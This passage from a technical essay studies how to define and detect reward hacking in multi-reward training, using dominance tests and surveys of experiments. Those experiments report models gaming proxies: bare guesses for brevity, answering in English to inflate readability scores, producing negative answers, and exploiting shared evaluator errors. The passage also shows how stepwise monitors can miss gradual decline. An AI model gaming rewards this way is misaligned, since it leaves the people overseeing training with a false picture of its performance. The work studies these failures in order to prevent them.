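A first attempt might send all of {A} to {A,K}, leave 0.3 of {K} where it is, and send the 0.2 from cleaning nothing to {A,B}. The remaining 0.1 of {K} then cannot be placed, because only {A,B} has room left and it does not include the kitchen. The standard flow algorithm corrects this by redirecting 0.1 of {A} from {A,K} to {A,B}, which makes room in {A,K} for the remaining 0.1 of {K}.

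If no such correction completes the flow, some upper set is a bottleneck. Probability that starts in an upper set can never leave it, because moving to a better outcome keeps it inside. The new policy must therefore give that set at least as much probability as the old one did. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, which equates the largest possible flow with the capacity of the narrowest bottleneck, the most probability we can place is

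1 − max over U of (π′(U) − π(U)).

This equals 1 exactly when no upper set has a shortfall. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, trace the connection between Strassen's theorem and network flows to a 1978 paper by Georges Hansel and Jean-Pierre Troallic.

Flow algorithms take time polynomial in the size of the network, so a monitor given the order and the two policies' probabilities can test weak dominance in time polynomial in the number of trajectories. The dominance is strict if the two distributions also differ. The conjecture of Drago and colleagues is thus wrong if we measure problem size by the number of trajectories, as they do when they count extensions.

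The number of trajectories can be as high as (SA)^H, with S situations, A actions and H time steps. Ten situations, four actions and 20 steps allow about 10³², far too many for any network. The flow test is practical if the policies can produce only a few trajectories, or if the designer ranks a small set of outcomes, such as which rooms are clean at the end.

Sampling trajectories does not fully solve this, because two samples from the same policy may have no trajectory in common. If most trajectories are also incomparable, the flow can match few of them, so neither policy appears to dominate even though the two are identical.

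### Degrees of dominance

Exact dominance is also fragile. In *Partial Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport*, Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2024) note that one normal distribution can dominate another only if their variances are identical, however far apart their means are. They propose a score from 0 to 1, equal to the highest probability, across all ways of pairing the old and new outcomes, that the new outcome is at least as good as the old one. For a finite set of outcomes, this score is the maximum flow described above, so the dominance test provides it even when dominance fails.

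One of the earlier policies cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise one random room. The other cleans two random rooms with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. If the robot switches from the two-room policy to the whole-house policy, we can move probability 0.4 from pairs of rooms to the whole house and 0.4 from nothing to single rooms, so the score is 0.8. The reverse switch scores 0.6, because only the probability on single rooms can move up. Both switches would get the verdict "undetermined", but the scores show that the first is closer to being an improvement.

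Kamihigashi and Stachurski justify their score with two axioms. Under the first, the score can be s only if part of the new distribution dominates part of the old one, where each part has a total probability of about s. Under the second, if a share λ of the new distribution dominates a share λ of the old one, the score must be at least λ. Only the largest share that can be ordered satisfies both axioms.

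The score is less suitable as a pass mark for each training step. Suppose a policy always gives a good outcome, and each update turns another 20% of the outcomes bad. Every update scores 0.8, so a monitor that accepts 0.8 raises no alarm, and after five updates every outcome is bad. This is the same step-by-step failure as before, but here it occurs even though the designer has ranked every pair of outcomes. Müller and Wiesel show that pass marks for some other measures of partial dominance are also not transitive.

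Their own measure avoids it by making an assumption about trade-offs. For the robot, let L be the smallest expected number of rooms lost when we pair old outcomes with new ones, and let G be the gain in the expected number of clean rooms. If G is not negative, the measure is

γ* = L / (G + L).

γ* is 0 for exact dominance, so lower values are better here. The switch from the two-room policy to the whole-house policy has L = 0.2 and G = 0.6, which gives γ* = 0.25. Müller and Wiesel prove that the new policy is therefore at least as good for every utility function under which each additional room is worth between 0.25 and 1. A household that never values one additional room more than four times as much as another should accept the switch.

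For any fixed γ below 1, counting a policy as better whenever γ* is at most γ gives a partial order. This order assumes a limit on the trade-offs, so it ranks more pairs than exact dominance does and can reveal a decline that the step-by-step monitor missed. Going from {K} to {A,B} loses one room and gains two, so L = 1, G = 1 and γ* = 0.5. If the household never values one room more than twice as much as another, {A,B} is better than {K}, and the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the robot moves from {A,B} to {K}.

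## Detection: what training experiments with several rewards show

When researchers score a model on several rewards, training can raise its scores on some and lower them on others. The new model is then incomparable with the old one, although summing the scores would still rank the two.

### Image models and the joint domination rate

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo using four learned reward models. CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict which images people like. The scores agreed with people's choices between images 60% of the time for CLIP, 73% for HPS, and about 88% for ICT and HP.

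The joint domination rate is the share of new images that score higher than the original model's image on every reward. The joint collapse rate is the share that score lower on every reward. Apart from ties, the remaining images are incomparable with the originals. PG-OT, the training method introduced with these measures, generates 50 images for each prompt, keeps the scores of those that no other image dominates, and trains the model towards these scores.

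| Training reward | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 8.1% | 9.1% | 82.8% |
| ICT only | 7.7% | 10.2% | 82.2% |
| HPS only | 8.0% | 3.1% | 88.9% |
| HP only | 13.7% | 4.1% | 82.2% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 13.4% | 2.6% | 84.0% |
| PG-OT | 17.1% | 2.4% | 80.5% |

If each of the four scores were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 1 image in 16, or 6.25%, would improve on all four. The model trained on HPS beat the original on HPS for 88% of prompts but on all four rewards for only 8%. Training on CLIP or ICT alone produced more images that scored lower than the original's on all four rewards than images that scored higher on all four.

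During training, the joint domination rate fell quickly in the single-reward runs and sharply under the weighted sum. Ba and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. Their measure resembles the strict test and has the same weakness. An image that goes from winning on all four rewards to winning on three lowers the rate as much as one that becomes worse on all four. A rising joint collapse rate would be stronger evidence because it counts actual declines, but the training curves show only the domination rate.

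The rate also compares individual images, whereas the definitions of hacking compare policies. The weighted-sum model in the table has a higher average score than the original on all four rewards, so it dominates the original by expected reward, even though only 13% of its images do.

Keeping the rewards separate exposed changes that a sum would have hidden. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. The unweighted sum of the four scores had risen by about 1%. In another test, Ba and colleagues followed one prompt through training, and human experts saw hacking from step 200. The sum of the average scores rose from 2.106 at step 100 to a peak of 2.133 at step 200, although CLIP and HPS had already fallen. A dominance test would have returned "undetermined", because ICT and HP had risen.

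The experts blamed HPS for the damage even though the HPS score was falling, so the separate scores did not identify the faulty reward. Ba and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o descriptions of the damage that each reward model typically causes and had it inspect images every 100 steps. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. In the main run it removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, each time returning to an earlier saved model. Ten annotators then compared images for 300 prompts not selected for training. They preferred PG-OT to the original model 76% of the time and to the weighted sum 80% of the time.

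### When one reward is easier to earn

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. The primary reward is 1 for a correct answer. In one test, an auxiliary reward is 1 for a response shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average. It then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

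The table gives results for the model Qwen3-4B on 1,498 held-out mathematics problems. Li and colleagues' proposed method, TAG, rewards brevity only when the answer is correct.

| Training reward | Correct | Short | Both | Correct + short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.06 |
| Correctness only | 50.3% | 19.9% | 11.8% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two | 20.7% | 100% | 20.7% | 1.21 |
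| TAG | 43.8% | 70.5% | 33.2% | 1.14 |

The model trained on the average of the rewards writes about nine tokens, just enough for a guess. It has the highest sum in the table, which hides that it scores lower on correctness than the model trained on correctness alone. Li and colleagues recognise hacking by this loss of correctness, together with the auxiliary behaviour taking over.

A designer who values correctness and brevity but has not ranked them would judge the guessing model differently. It is better than the original model on both, probably because the original often hit the 512-token limit before finishing. It is incomparable with the model trained on correctness, and no model in the table dominates it. Neither the reversal test nor the containment test would flag it. Li and colleagues can call it hacking because they treat correctness as primary, which lets them rank the guessing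 model below the one trained on correctness.

Li and colleagues' formal definition resembles the containment test, but it assumes a true reward that ranks every pair of policies. An aggregate reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that scores highest on it, some lower-scoring policy is better by the true reward. Suppose an easy behaviour is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while a hard one is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If the proxy is the sum of the two rewards, the easy behaviour scores 1.10 and the hard one 1.01. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, their true values are 0.19 and 0.83, so the proxy exhibits hacking. If the true weights are equal, the easy behaviour is also better by the true reward, and there is no hacking. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO ends with the easy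 behaviour from any starting point, provided the aggregation rule is symmetric in the two rewards and gives credit for either one alone.

Their other tests use auxiliary rewards that nobody would want for their own sake. One rewards negative answers, to imitate a faulty grader. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the average of this reward and correctness raised its share of negative answers from 7% to 99% and cut correct answers from 50% to 6.5%. If correctness is the only true reward, the trained policy is worse than the starting one. If negativity were also listed as a true reward, the two policies would be incomparable, so adding a true reward can hide a failure as well as reveal one.

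Lowering the weight on the auxiliary reward doesn't protect reliably, partly because of how GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose two of eight responses are short and none is correct. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short responses earn 0.1 and the others 0, so the short ones are 1.73 standard deviations above the average. With a weight of 0.001, the figure is the same. When Li and colleagues gave the reward for negative answers a weight of 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B ended with 99.9% negative answers and 2.7% correct ones.

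TAG scores a wrong answer 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. To choose which reward takes priority, Li and colleagues first train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then pick the reward that changed the model least, which was correctness in every setting. In programming tests that rewarded fast code, TAG kept Qwen3-4B's success rate over four attempts at 59.5%, against 59.3% for correctness alone, and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. The success rate fell to 35% when the model was trained on the average of the two rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TAG does not handle objectives in which several rewards, or none, deserve priority.

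### Rewards on different scales

One reward can also dominate training because its scores vary more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO sums rewards, the training signal mostly follows the one with the larger variance. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises each reward before summing, which makes both correlations 0.71.

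One training experiment used translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini, rather than either reward, provided the final measure of quality by comparing each translation with the original model's.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
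| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, original | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama learned to raise its readability score by answering in English. The sum of the accuracy and readability scores rose, so the problem was visible only in the separate accuracy score. But accuracy also fell and readability rose for Sarashina, a Japanese model, and the judge preferred its new translations. Treating every drop in one score as hacking would have meant rejecting this improvement. The two scores also don't cover everything that affects the judge's preferences. With MO-GRPO, a third model, Qwen, stayed at 0.67 on accuracy and rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 on readability, yet the judge preferred the result 89% of the time.

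In translation into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 15% to 69%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 6%. Ichihara and colleagues removed most of the difference between the methods by adding a large penalty for the wrong language to the reward. GRPO's share then fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

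Standardising does not help when the rewards already have the same scale and one is easier to earn. In the brevity test by Li and colleagues, MO-GRPO left Qwen3-4B with 20.2% correct answers, all of them short. They also adapted the training reward of PG-OT to language models, without the GPT-4o inspector, and got 19.4%. The adapted reward gives the same score to every response that no other response in its group dominates. If no response is both correct and short, a correct long response and a wrong short one therefore earn the same score. Because the reward treats these incomparable responses as tied, training favours the one that is easier to produce.

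### Requiring the rewards to agree

The simplest agreement rule gives a score of 1 only if every reward is satisfied. Li and colleagues tested it for correctness and brevity, and Qwen3-4B again ended with bare guesses, 20.5% of them correct. TAG reached 33.2% joint success, so the rule did not maximise even the outcome it rewarded. Guessing was probably the easiest way to get some short correct answers early in training, and the model then kept doing it. A definition based only on the proxy's optimum would miss this failure.

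The agreement rule can also favor a model that has a lower average on every reward. Suppose half of one model's responses are both correct and short, and the other half are neither. Of a second model's responses, 20% are both, 40% are only correct and 40% are only short. The second model has higher rates of correctness and brevity, 60% each against 50%, but the agreement rule scores it 0.2 and the first 0.5. If the true objective consists of the two separate rates, the rule reverses the order of the two models.

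Researchers who train models with rubrics, which are checklists for grading responses, use partial agreement rules. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a response can miss a critical item and make up for it on easier ones when item scores are added. It also describes how grouping items that must all hold prevents this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items earn only partial credit. With such rules, the designer fills in part of the incomplete objective by specifying which trade-offs to reject. Optional items can still offset one another.

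Earlier work mostly combined several reward models into one score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that ensembles are more robust when their members come from different pretraining runs than when they share one pretrained model. It also cites Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving's 2022 finding that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on the combined judgments of several evaluators and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most evaluators endorsed. Errors shared among evaluators can therefore make a worse policy appear to dominate a better one.

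These rules change the reward the model gets for a response. None of these experiments tests each update to the whole policy and accepts it only if it is an improvement under every reward. The closest is *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, in which the agent checks new experience before learning from it. A variant that compared the policy before and after each update did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy changed, the agent's learned reward and value estimates already favoured the new behaviour. A stepwise monitor can therefore fail even when all steps are comparable, if its measure changes along with the policy.

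### Uneven variation across learned axes

Another kind of alarm monitors how much responses differ on each axis. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a preference model that compares pairs of responses on three learned axes. The axes correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The method standardises the scores on each axis separately and then adds them.

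At each step t, the monitor calculates the share αᵢ(t) of the total variance that comes from axis i and compares these shares with the starting ones:

D(t) = Σ αᵢ(t) log(αᵢ(t)/αᵢ(0)).

If the three axes start with equal shares, D is 0.15 when one axis reaches 60% and the other two have 20% each, and 0.28 when it reaches 70%. When D exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of any axis whose share has grown and holds the policy closer to a reference model.

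The held-out measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with its own. The score corrects for length. The table gives win rates with preference models of two sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8B | on | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
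| 2B | off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2B | on | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |

With the controller off, the win rate rose and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimising a proxy. The controller prevented most of the fall. D is less convincing as an alarm. At the end of the third epoch, it was 0.11 for the 8B run without the controller and 0.18 for the 2B run, both below the threshold, although both win rates had already dropped. D may have crossed the threshold earlier, but Umer and colleagues report only end-of-run values for these comparisons.

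Separate axes helped training. When the researchers standardised all three together, the 8B win rate after three epochs fell from 56.5% to 52.3% and responses became about 30% longer. A preference model with only one axis reached 44.2%. But these results do not show that the alarm specifically detects declines. Variance measures how much responses differ on an axis, and the average can rise or fall while the variance grows. With the threshold lowered to 0.05, the win rate was 52.4%, slightly worse than with no controller. Umer and colleagues attribute this to the controller undoing useful specialisation.

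The alarm does not closely match any of the three candidate definitions. The preference model allows cycles, so its comparisons may not form a partial order. The training signal is still a sum, so a large enough gain on one axis can outweigh losses on the others.

### Testing the definitions on the same runs

None of these experiments compares the candidate definitions on the same set of trained policies to see which best identifies proxy hacking. Li and colleagues come closest, since they test several training methods on the same tasks, but they judge every method by correctness.

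For a direct comparison, researchers could train copies of one model on about ten different proxies and save 20 policies from each run. Ten proxies would give 200 policies and 19,900 pairs. Some proxies should ignore one of the true rewards, because these can pass the reversal test and fail containment. Others should include something worthless, like a bonus for negative answers. The researchers would also need measures of quality that no run had trained on, such as unit tests, running times and human ratings. Most of the axes in the experiments above are learned proxies, so a policy can hack the measurement along with the reward.

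Before training, the designer would write down which trade-offs are acceptable, which are not, and which remain open and why. The researchers could then apply every definition to the same pairs of policies, using all saved policies as the available set for the containment test. People who did not know which policy was which would judge a sample of the pairs and could answer "incomparable". For each definition, the researchers would count the declines it missed and the acceptable changes it flagged. They would separately report the pairs that people could not rank.

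If two policies are equally good on four axes and the measurement errors are independent, the policies will look incomparable seven times out of eight, because either one is equally likely to score higher on each axis. The strict test would therefore flag many changes that were only noise unless the researchers repeated the measurements and set a minimum difference in advance.
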